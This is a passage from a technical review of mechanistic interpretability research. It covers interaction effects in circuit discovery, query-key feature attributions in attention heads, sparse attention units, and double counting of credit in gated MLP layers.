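These labels are closely related to the interaction $I$ between an edge and the rest of the network, which is the difference between the edge's noising and denoising effects. When the clean value of the score is higher, an AND label corresponds to a positive interaction, an OR label to a negative one, and an additive label to one near zero. The scheme divides a continuous quantity into three categories, with boundaries that depend on each circuit's cut-off.

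In practice the outcome also depends on the discovery method. Chen and colleagues test three:

- ACDC works backwards from the output and removes edges one at a time, making a removal permanent if the output hardly changes.
- EAP is the gradient estimate introduced earlier, which scores each edge with all the others left in place.
- EdgePruning learns a mask over all the edges together, under a limit on how many it may keep.

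With noising, EAP misses both edges of an OR gate. ACDC removes the first edge it tests, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. EdgePruning also keeps only one, since a second would count toward its limit on edges without improving the output.

This explains why a circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still be incomplete. A circuit is faithful if its output stays close to the model's when everything outside it is corrupted, and complete if the behaviour collapses when the circuit itself is removed. Chen and colleagues reason that the smallest faithful circuit contains all the AND and additive edges but only one edge from each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit contains all the OR and additive edges but only one edge from each AND gate. They address this by combining the two kinds of intervention in each discovery method, for instance by adding the noising and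 denoising effects that ACDC measures for an edge.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues ran the three methods on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". The circuits ranged from 100 to 5,000 edges.

The most direct test of the labels, on IOI, removed one or two edges at random from the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver. The measure of damage was KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two additive edges did significantly more damage than removing one.

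Part of this result follows from how edges are labelled. An edge gets the OR label because it is absent from the noising circuit, which means that removing it alone has little effect. The AND result is better evidence, since the labels aren't based on removing pairs of edges. These pairs also can't be chains mistaken for conjunctions, because two edges into the same receiver don't lie on one path. The additive result is weaker, since a larger effect from two edges need not equal the sum of their separate effects. KL divergence is also a poor scale for testing whether effects add up, because it grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits.

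The completeness results matched the theory's prediction. Removing the combined method's circuits damaged performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size, and the gap was widest for EAP, which misses OR edges altogether.

The combined circuits were also more stable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits disagreed. On IOI, the average disagreement was higher for noising alone in every case:

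| Circuit size | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edges | 3.4 more | 0.6 more | 8.4 more |
| 1,000 edges | 21.8 more | 4.7 more | 89.6 more |
| 5,000 edges | 127 more | 14.5 more | 509.5 more |

Arbitrary choices among OR edges would produce this pattern, since ACDC's choice depends on its search order and EdgePruning's on the initial mask. But the combined version of EdgePruning averages two separately trained masks, which would probably reduce the variation even in a model without OR gates.

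Combined circuits were generally about as faithful as noising circuits, and both were more faithful than denoising circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this lack of improvement over noising circuits and describe their contribution as largely theoretical. Their argument also implies this result, since one edge per OR gate is enough for faithfulness. The exception was EAP, whose noising circuits were clearly less faithful than the combined ones, which is consistent with the argument because they lack even that one edge.

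To see which parts of the IOI circuit the gates join, Chen and colleagues looked up the role of each head in the ACDC circuits, using the original analysis by Wang and colleagues. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. For example, induction heads, which look for what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, received AND edges from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that pass on the previous token. Induction needs both kinds of information, so an AND is plausible. OR gates joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-Inhibition head, which suggests that the senders can replace one another. Additive gates often combined early and late layers, and they included the three main Name Mover Heads, whose contributions add up at the output.

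It is still unclear how common each type of gate is. ACDC returned nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive edges, EAP returned far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning returned few AND or OR edges. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to the methods, so the counts are a poor description of GPT-2 small. However, additive gates had the largest effect on the output across the tasks and methods.

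### Where the labels fail

The scheme can mislabel edges even in the gates it defines. For a two-input OR gate, ACDC's noising circuit keeps one edge and its denoising circuit keeps both, so the rule labels the shared edge additive. The rule also labels one edge of every two-input AND gate additive, and the same errors occur with EdgePruning. Only EAP would label both edges correctly, but the gates that Chen and colleagues examined on IOI came from ACDC.

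The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes additive edges that the denoising circuit is too small to include, and these are mislabelled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Their measures of mislabelling were acceptable when the sizes were about equal, so they matched the sizes from then on.

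Making the two sets of edges the same size is convenient, but it forces the number of AND edges to equal the number of OR edges, whatever the model computes. This is because two sets of equal size always have the same number of members that the other lacks. Even a network with many conjunctions and hardly any backups would get equal counts.

Other gates cause different errors. Suppose $B$ is on only when $A_1$ is on and $A_2$ is off. If both senders are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one, $B$ is off in both runs. Noising $A_2$ turns $B$ on, while noising $A_1$ has no effect. In the denoising run, restoring $A_1$ turns $B$ on, while restoring $A_2$ has no effect. The rule therefore labels the edge from $A_2$ AND and the edge from $A_1$ OR, although both belong to the same gate. If the clean run has $A_1$ on and $A_2$ off, and the corrupted run has the reverse, both edges are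 labeled AND, so the label depends on the pair of prompts as well as the gate.

The same calculation for other functions, testing one edge at a time with all inputs on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one, gives:

| What $B$ computes | Noising finds | Denoising finds | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ and $A_2$ | both | neither | AND |
| $A_1$ or $A_2$ | neither | both | OR |
| $A_1 + A_2$ | both | both | additive |
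| $A_1$ and not $A_2$ | $A_2$ | $A_1$ | one AND, one OR |
| exactly one of $A_1$, $A_2$ | both | both | additive |
| at least two of $A_1$, $A_2$, $A_3$ | none | none | none |

The last row shows the most serious failure, because the three inputs completely determine $B$ and the method finds none of them. Chen and colleagues claim that any circuit is a combination of their three gates. Majority is an OR of three ANDs, but the graph would need extra nodes for those ANDs, and a real component may compute the whole function internally. The gates also don't include negation, which matters in practice because suppression is common in the circuits described so far. For example, features for well-known people switch off Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features.

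Finally, labeling an edge as AND does not identify which other edges it combines with. A receiver with four AND edges might compute $A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge A_4$, or it might add $A_1 \wedge A_2$ to $A_3 \wedge A_4$. In both cases noising finds every edge and denoising finds none. Removing $A_1$ and $A_3$ together would distinguish the two, because it does no more damage than removing $A_1$ alone in the first case and twice as much in the second. The experiment that removed two edges at random used this kind of test, but it pooled the results by gate type and so did not recover which edges go together.

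### Interactions between two edges with the same target

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, define an interaction for a specific pair of edges. Both edges lead to the same input of one component, which reads a vector $u$ in the clean run. Corrupting the first edge adds a change $\Delta_1$ to this vector, and corrupting the second adds $\Delta_2$. If $L(u)$ is the task score when the component reads $u$ and the rest of the computation follows from there, the interaction is

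$$I(e_1, e_2) = L(u + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2) - L(u + \Delta_1) - L(u + \Delta_2) + L(u) \approx \Delta_1^{\top} Q\, \Delta_2$$

where $Q$ holds the second derivatives of the score at the clean input. This is the same four-way difference as before, and the approximation has the same form as the earlier formula for a component and its bypass, but now both inputs are named edges.

Tan and colleagues prove that the approximation holds for small changes and a smooth score, but it fails for the simplest conjunction, $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. At $a = b = 1$, the second derivatives are all zero, so the estimate is zero, but the true interaction is 1 because removing both inputs crosses the threshold. Gates that switch on and off still require the four measurements.

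Tan and colleagues use the formula to motivate a new approach to circuit discovery. Most methods score each edge more or less separately and start over for every model and task. They instead trained a graph neural network on many models whose circuits are known. The network passes information between related edges before scoring them. Apart from a few additions, the models came from InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers trained to follow known programs.

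On 16 held-out cases, the network's median AUROC was 0.946. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Switching off the exchange of information lowered the median to 0.926. Another method, which scores edges from fixed features of the weights and must be fitted to each case separately, reached 0.950.

The gain of 0.02 is modest, and Tan and colleagues caution that it may not come only from interactions. Neighbouring edges carry other useful information, such as whether an edge leads to anything that matters. The network also predicts only whether an edge belongs to the circuit, not which edges interact or how. The models are not ideal for studying interactions either, because InterpBench's programs are compiled with Tracr, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues found negligible interactions in most of the Tracr models they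 tested. InterpBench trains new transformers on the compiled programs to get more natural weights, which may bring some interactions back, but the AUROC scores don't measure how many.

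## Attention as a product of query, key and value features

The conjunctions described so far come from applying a threshold to a sum. Attention creates interactions more directly, by multiplying signals. A head multiplies information from two token positions to set how strongly one attends to the other, then multiplies the result by the information it copies between them.

### The attention score as a sum of feature pairs

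Let $x_q$ be the residual stream vector at the position that receives information (the query position), and $x_k$ the vector at a position the head may copy from (the key position). The head transforms these vectors with two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and takes the dot product of the results. This gives the attention score:

$$s = (W_Q x_q)^{\top}(W_K x_k) = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

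The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this property to explain attention scores in terms of features. They train an SAE on the residual stream and write each vector in terms of its active features, a constant bias $b$ and the SAE's error $e$:

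$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j d_j + b + e_k$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the feature activations at the two positions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' decoder vectors. Multiplying everything out gives

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, d_i^{\top} W_{QK} d_j + \sum_i a_i\, d_i^{\top} W_{QK}(b + e_k) + \sum_j a'_j\, (b+e_q)^{\top} W_{QK} d_j + (b+e_q)^{\top} W_{QK} (b+e_k)$$

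Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. The terms add up exactly to the score. If 100 features are active at each position, the first sum alone has 10,000 terms, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

If a researcher removes features by setting their activations to zero and leaves the biases and errors in place, the score's term for each pair of features is that pair's Möbius coefficient. The terms that combine a feature with a bias or an error add up to the feature's individual coefficient. Every set of three or more features has a coefficient of zero, so the score's interaction order is at most two.

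Many real models also normalise the residual stream before computing queries and keys, and the method replaces this step with a linear approximation. Rotary embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, make $W_{QK}$ depend on the distance between the two positions, so part of the score comes from information that isn't in the residual stream. The researchers expect the basic approach to extend to all common types of attention.

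### From scores to outputs

A head converts its scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. It then uses the weights to average what it copies from each position:

$$\alpha_p = \frac{e^{s_p}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_p \alpha_p\, O V x_p$$

The matrices $V$ and $O$ make up the OV circuit. The effect of a feature at the source position also depends on the attention weight $\alpha_p$, which depends on at least one query feature and one key feature.

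Take a head that can attend to two positions. Its score at the first position is 4 if a query feature $q$ and a key feature $k$ are both present, and 0 otherwise. Its score at the second position is always 0. The first position also has a value feature $v$ that contributes 1 to whatever the head copies, and the second position contributes nothing. With everything present, the output is $e^4/(e^4+1)$, or 0.982. Without $q$ or $k$, the head divides its attention equally and the output is 0.5. A graph with frozen attention draws a single edge of 0.982 from $v$ to the output, which leads to these predictions:

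| Features present | True output | Prediction with frozen attention |
|---|---|---|
| $q$, $k$, $v$ | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| $q$, $v$ | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| $k$, $v$ | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| $v$ | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| $q$, $k$ | 0 | 0 |

The edge correctly gives the effect of removing $v$ alone. But the graph has no edges from $q$ or $k$, even though removing either one lowers the output by 0.482. With $v$ present, the interaction between $q$ and $k$ is $0.982 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.482$. Without $v$, the output is always zero, so the interaction is also zero. The 0.482 is therefore a third-order Möbius coefficient, which belongs to all three features together.

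A causal graph can contain the interaction between query, key and value features if it has nodes for the score and the attention weight, and if each node keeps its function (a product, then a softmax, then another product). The graph then gives the right output for every combination of the three features. QK attributions provide the first product, but researchers still have to work out which heads and scores matter for a given edge.

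### Which heads carry an edge

In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge between features several layers apart can sum over many routes through attention heads. If each layer has 12 heads, a signal can cross it through any one of them or bypass them all, so five layers allow $13^5$ routes, or about 370,000, before counting the token positions along the way.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by making every edge cross only one attention layer. They train SAEs on the residual stream at each layer and draw edges only between features in adjacent layers, so the features act as checkpoints. Each edge then has a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that simply stays in the residual stream. The attention part is

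$$\sum_{h} a_s a_t \left(d_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, d_s\right) \alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $s$ is the source feature at position $p_s$, $t$ is the target feature at position $p_t$, and $\alpha_h(p_s,p_t)$ is the weight with which head $h$ attends from the target's position to the source's. Each head's term is its head loading for that edge. To explain an edge, a researcher finds the heads with the largest loadings and then reads the QK attributions for those heads at those two positions.

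Unlike transcoders, residual-stream SAEs leave the MLP's nonlinearity in place, so the MLP part of each edge is a gradient computed at one prompt. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that these attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for that prompt.

They also tried two alternatives. One adds SAE features for each attention layer's output to a graph of transcoder features. The other uses multitoken transcoders. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, describes these as a replacement in which each feature has its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the patterns of the layer's heads. Both alternatives break up the long routes, but their reconstruction errors accumulated over the layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

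### Matching features across positions

Kamath and colleagues revisited prompts that the earlier graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku had left partly unexplained. For the prompt about visiting Aunt Sally, they found that a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The QK attributions suggest that these heads attend more strongly to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles.

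To test this, they scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at the word "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. This left the content available for copying unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead, which is fairly good evidence that the features affect the answer by directing attention.

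The word "Sally" first has to acquire a feature for being an aunt's name. Another set of heads copies this information from the word before it. Their scores come mostly from one kind of pair, with "first name" features on the query side and features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. The key feature in the later step is thus itself the result of an earlier product. Repeating the name depends on a query, key and value feature in the first step and on another query and value feature in the second, so at least five features act jointly. (The researchers set aside word order, which would matter if the text contained several names with titles.)

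Some heads match features that are related but not identical. A 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread applies QK attribution to a head that links "gleam" in a poem to an earlier line ending in "dream". The largest feature pairs in this head involve a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line. In a head that copies exactly, the largest pairs would instead match a feature for the current token with a feature for whatever followed that token earlier.

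A score usually has several such pairs. When the prompt names "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, while features for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. Kamath and colleagues found no strong contributions from the cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt and uncle features. Reporting only each feature's total contribution to the score would have hidden this pattern, because totals don't show which features interact. They add that this account is greatly simplified, since there are several other independent pairs.

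Parallel pairs can act as backups for each other even though their contributions to the score add up. In the two-position example, suppose a second pair of features also adds 4 to the first position's score, for a total of 8. The output is then 0.9997. Removing one pair lowers it by 0.018, but removing both lowers it by 0.4997. The softmax makes the sum behave almost like an OR, so a researcher who tested one pair at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

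Other heads can hide an effect in the same way. In the "Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts.

Two other cases show how a feature outside an edge can control it. In the first, Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (the opposite of "small" is) with "grand". The earlier graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness but didn't explain why the meaning was reversed. A limited set of attention heads carries these edges, and their scores depend partly on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model predicted "petit" itself and near-synonyms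 such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. The edge from small to large in a pairwise graph doesn't show that it depends on the request for an opposite.

In the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads that select option B respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. These features combine with the bias on the query side, which gives the heads some tendency to attend to correct answers in any context. They also combine with query features that are active when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Under the earlier definitions, the first contribution to the attention score is an individual effect and the second is an interaction. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the text of option B and adding them to option A or option C, and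 they regard the results as validating it.

The researchers explained the attention in the last step, but it relies on the model recognising 1945 as correct, which remains largely unexplained. The "correct answer" features seem to arise from features for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

### Concordance and discordance heads

The clearest example of an edge that depends on other features comes from a yes-or-no question. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question.

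The graph for yellow has a "plausible properties of things" feature, and the graph for red has a "discordant statements" feature. Both receive strong inputs from features on the word "banana". The exact features differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that would explain the opposite results. The difference lies in which heads carry the edges. The researchers call them concordance heads in the yellow case and discordance heads in the red case.

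The QK attributions explain which set is active. The query comes from the colour word and the key from "banana". The pair of yellow and banana features raises the score of the concordance heads and lowers that of the discordance heads, and the pair of red and banana features does the opposite. Each set of heads then copies similar information from "banana" but turns it into a different feature:

| Colour in the question | Heads that attend to "banana" | Feature they promote | Answer |
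|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Concordance heads | Plausible properties of things | Yes |
| Red | Discordance heads | Discordant statements | No |

The two graphs would therefore contain edges from much the same banana features to different targets. The colour determines which edge appears, but neither edge starts from the colour. Averaging the edges over many prompts would be even more misleading, because "banana" would appear to weakly support both conclusions.

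On the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the query inputs of the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head of either type also flipped the answer, and scaling several heads together had a larger effect.

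Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Acceptance would then resemble a logical AND, and rejection a logical OR. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as only one possibility. The asymmetry could also reflect how strongly each set of heads affects the output.

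The same heads appear to check sums. Given "18+5=23?", the query side has a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5, which interacts with the feature for "5". This interaction raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores. If the question has 6 in place of 5, both effects reverse. The evidence for sums comes from attention patterns and QK attributions, so it is weaker than the evidence for the banana example.

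The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ also provide some support that doesn't depend on the SAE. They tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. A positive eigenvalue means that a direction raises the score when it is present at both positions, which a head that detects agreement would need.

### What the feature pairs leave open

QK attributions add up to a score, but the model uses attention weights, which depend on the scores at every position. In the two-position example, a score of 4 gives a weight of 0.982 because the other position scores 0. If the other position also scored 4, the weight would be 0.5. If a hundred other positions each scored 0, it would be 0.35. The QK attributions for the first position are the same in all three cases.

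Comparing two positions at a time avoids part of this problem. The softmax denominator cancels when one weight is divided by another, so

$$\log\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2} = s_1 - s_2$$

and the difference between two lists of QK attributions explains exactly why a head prefers one position to the other. However, a long prompt has many rival positions. The method of Kamath and colleagues computes attributions for all of them, including negative ones, but finding the important inhibitory effects still requires manual inspection.

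The interventions also test less than the diagrams suggest. Suppressing a query feature removes every pair that includes it, so the result shows that the feature matters to those heads but not which key feature it must be paired with. Confirming a particular interaction would take the four measurements described earlier. The cases also come from individual prompts. The researchers caution that they label each head by its role on that prompt and generally expect it to have other roles elsewhere.

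The error terms can account for much of a score even when they have no readable meaning. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for features in the joint query-key space instead of the residual stream, and finds small subspaces in which aligned queries and keys produce a high score. In large language models, some of these subspaces correspond to semantic categories and others to binding, which is how a model keeps track of which items belong together. Since the score is linear in the query, splitting the query into these components also splits the score, and the remainder directly measures how much the components fail to explain.

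### Sparse attention units

QK attribution takes the model's heads as given, but a head may be a poor unit of explanation. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, argue that models have attention superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and one job is spread over several heads. They cite an earlier study that failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2, and a constructed example in which two heads implement five separate attention operations. If a head does several jobs, the list of feature pairs behind its score mixes those jobs and may be misleading.

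Their remedy is Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which does for an attention layer roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. It learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input, using thousands of small attention units in place of a few heads. Each unit reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back. At position $i$, its activation is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \leq i} \alpha_{ij}\, w_v x_j$$

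where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the unit's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $w_v$ is the direction it reads. The layer keeps only the units with the largest activations at each position. For Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, He and colleagues trained about 6,000 units per layer and kept 64 active per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 heads per layer, they trained about 32,000 and kept 128 active.

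The units often correspond to more specific versions of known heads. One unit in Pythia-160M is an induction unit for the word "you". It responds when the current token is a word such as "thank" and "you" followed that same word earlier in the context. Its behaviour is divided almost equally between two of the original heads, so an analysis of either head alone would have found only part of it. About a quarter of the learned units are spread over several heads in this way.

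Simpler units don't necessarily make the interactions simpler. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so any later computation that depends on the exact number has to combine all three units.

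Lorsa simplifies what a unit copies much more than where it attends. He et al. wanted each unit to have a one-dimensional QK circuit as well, but performance dropped considerably when they reduced its dimension. They kept the original dimension and saved parameters by having groups of units (64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B) share the same query and key weights. Units in a group therefore have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they read and write. They suggest that some operations may need many dimensions, since an induction unit has to match a large number of possible previous tokens. If so, a short list of feature pairs could never fully describe why such a unit attends where it does.

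Lorsa units in Pythia-160M were about as interpretable as SAE features in an automated test of how well descriptions predict activations. The units scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Most of the units were inactive, and early attempts to find units whose outputs feed the queries or keys of later units failed, although the "Sally" example depends on this kind of connection. The errors of Lorsa and of SAEs trained on the same layer were correlated in size and direction, so replacing one with the other may not recover what is missing.

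The same group, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, has since combined the two kinds of replacement, using transcoders for the MLP layers and Lorsa for the attention layers. The team dates these "complete replacement models" to 12 February 2026 in the project notes for its software library, *Llamascopium*. Their graphs have nodes for each attention layer's units alongside the transcoder features, so an edge no longer has to hide a long chain of heads, and the MLP part keeps the advantages of transcoders. The risk is that errors accumulate when a graph is built from separate replacements for each layer's components, which led Kamath and colleagues to choose residual-stream SAEs.

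In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users could generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention unit, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, both individually and in pairs. The pairwise list is the important one for interactions because, as with "Mary" and "Sue", individual totals don't show which query feature goes with which key feature.

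The approach also works outside language. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) decomposes a network that solves 93.2% of a set of checkmate puzzles without searching through possible moves. The board's squares take the place of tokens, so attention carries information from one square to another. Each layer has 16,384 attention units and the same number of transcoder features, with 30 of each active per square. The attention units are initialized from the network's own query and key weights and use the same form of attention as the network.

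Another option is to change the model so that its attention is easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further to make its attention patterns sparse, then builds attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. Compared with ordinary GPT-2, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key connections and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution behind an edge. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", it needed five heads instead of more than forty, and the time to compute a graph fell from several hours to several minutes. Fewer heads leave fewer scores to decompose, but the graph describes the retrained model, which may do the task differently from the original.

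## Gating inside MLP layers and normalisation

Attention multiplies information from two token positions. Many language models also multiply signals from the same position inside their MLP layers, and almost all language models divide each activation vector by its overall size.

### How a gated layer works

An ordinary MLP layer applies a linear map, an activation function and a second linear map. A gated layer has a third linear map, whose output it multiplies by the output of the activation function:

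$$y = W_{down}\big[\sigma(W_{gate}\,x) \odot (W_{up}\,x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry is one neuron. A neuron with gate weights $g$, value weights $v$ and output weights $w$ adds

$$\sigma(g \cdot x)\,(v \cdot x)\,w$$

to the residual stream. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) calls $\sigma(g \cdot x)$ the neuron's activation and $v \cdot x$ its content.

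In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several activation functions in the gate. To keep the number of parameters equal, the gated layers had a third fewer neurons than the ordinary ones. After full training, the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 1.677 with ordinary ReLU layers, 1.633 with a GELU gate and 1.636 with a Swish gate, where $\text{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. The Swish version, SwiGLU, is now common. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the models that use it. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement beyond "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

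Suppose that a SwiGLU neuron's gate depends only on feature $A$ and its value side only on feature $B$, each with weight 1. If $A$ has activation 3 and $B$ has activation 2, the neuron outputs $2.86 \times 2 = 5.72$. Removing either feature reduces the output to zero, so the interaction equals the whole output. If $A$ has activation 1 instead, the output is 1.46. If another feature also feeds the gate and brings its input to −1, the output is −0.54, because Swish is slightly negative at −1. An edge from $B$ to this neuron would have a weight of 5.72 on one prompt and −0.54 on another, although $B$ has the same activation on both.

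In a real layer, a feature can have weights on both sides. Without the activation function, a neuron's output would be

$$\Big(\sum_i g_i a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_j a_j\Big) = \sum_i g_i v_i\, a_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} (g_i v_j + g_j v_i)\, a_i a_j$$

where $a_i$ is a feature's activation, and $g_i$ and $v_i$ are its weights on the two sides. If absent features have activation zero, the squares are the features' individual Möbius coefficients and the cross terms are their pairwise ones. The interaction order is at most two, as it is for an attention score. Swish adds higher orders because it curves. How much gating a neuron does also depends on how its weight vectors line up, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts neurons into six classes on this basis. A neuron whose gate and value weights are parallel multiplies one combination of features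 by a function of the same combination, so no separate signal controls it.

### Double counting

Many attribution methods multiply each input's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. For a product $ab$ at $a = b = 1$, both gradients are 1, so each input receives a credit of 1 and the credits sum to 2, although the output is 1. Each credit correctly gives the drop in output from removing that input alone, but adding the credits counts the same interaction twice.

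In a product of $k$ factors, the gradient for each factor is the product of the others. Every factor therefore receives the full output as credit, and the total is $k$ times too large. More generally, if scaling all the inputs by $c$ scales the output by $c^k$, Euler's theorem gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\, f(x)$$

The credits add up to the output only when $k = 1$, as in a linear function.

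The error is worse when the same source feeds both factors, because the credit is then wrong even for that source considered alone. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an input of 3 reaches one factor through a weight of 4 and the other through a weight of 5. The product is $12 \times 15 = 180$, so removing the input lowers the output by 180, but gradient times activation estimates 360.

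In a gated MLP, the gate and the value it multiplies are always computed from the same input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the curved part of the activation function is frozen, gradient times activation assigns credit totalling exactly twice the layer's output. The doubling repeats at every gated layer along a path, so a path through ten of them would receive 1,024 times its proper credit.

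The usual correction comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass the output score backwards and divide it among the inputs at each step. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) pointed out that products break the rule that credit should be conserved, and rescaled the credits to restore it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes a later version that gives each of two factors half the credit. Arora et al. and Edin et al. both halve the gradient at products.

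Halving corrects the total but changes what an edge means. For $ab$ at $a = b = 1$, each input now gets 0.5, which is a fair share of the output but not the effect of removing an input. The sum $(a+b)/2$ would get the same two edges, so the corrected graph no longer shows that the inputs multiply. The shares also depend on how the product is grouped. Dividing $abc$ three ways gives each factor a third, whereas halving it as $(ab)c$ gives $c$ a half and $a$ and $b$ a quarter each. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component contributes much more to one factor than to the other.

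A method that uses halving still works well in practice. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely. Their method needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients they tested against needed ten. Because their method also froze the normalisation, the attention patterns and the sigmoid part of Swish, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of halving.

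Edin and colleagues isolated the effect of correcting for double counting in a test of which input tokens matter. They removed the tokens with the highest credit and measured how much the model's prediction deteriorated. On a set of yes-or-no questions, leaving out the correction lowered this score from 0.59 to 0.09 for Gemma-2 2B and from 0.69 to 0.45 for Llama-3.2 1B. The correction covered products in attention as well as in MLPs. These results are good evidence that double counting distorts rankings of importance, but a better ranking doesn't identify which features gate which.

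### Bilinear layers as tensors

Removing the activation function from the gate leaves a bilinear layer, which computes only products of pairs. In Shazeer's comparison its log-perplexity was 1.648, better than ReLU and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use the fact that all the interactions in such a layer can be read from its weights. For any output direction $t$,

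$$t \cdot y = x^{\top} Q\, x, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_n (t \cdot w_n)\,(g_n v_n^{\top} + v_n g_n^{\top})$$

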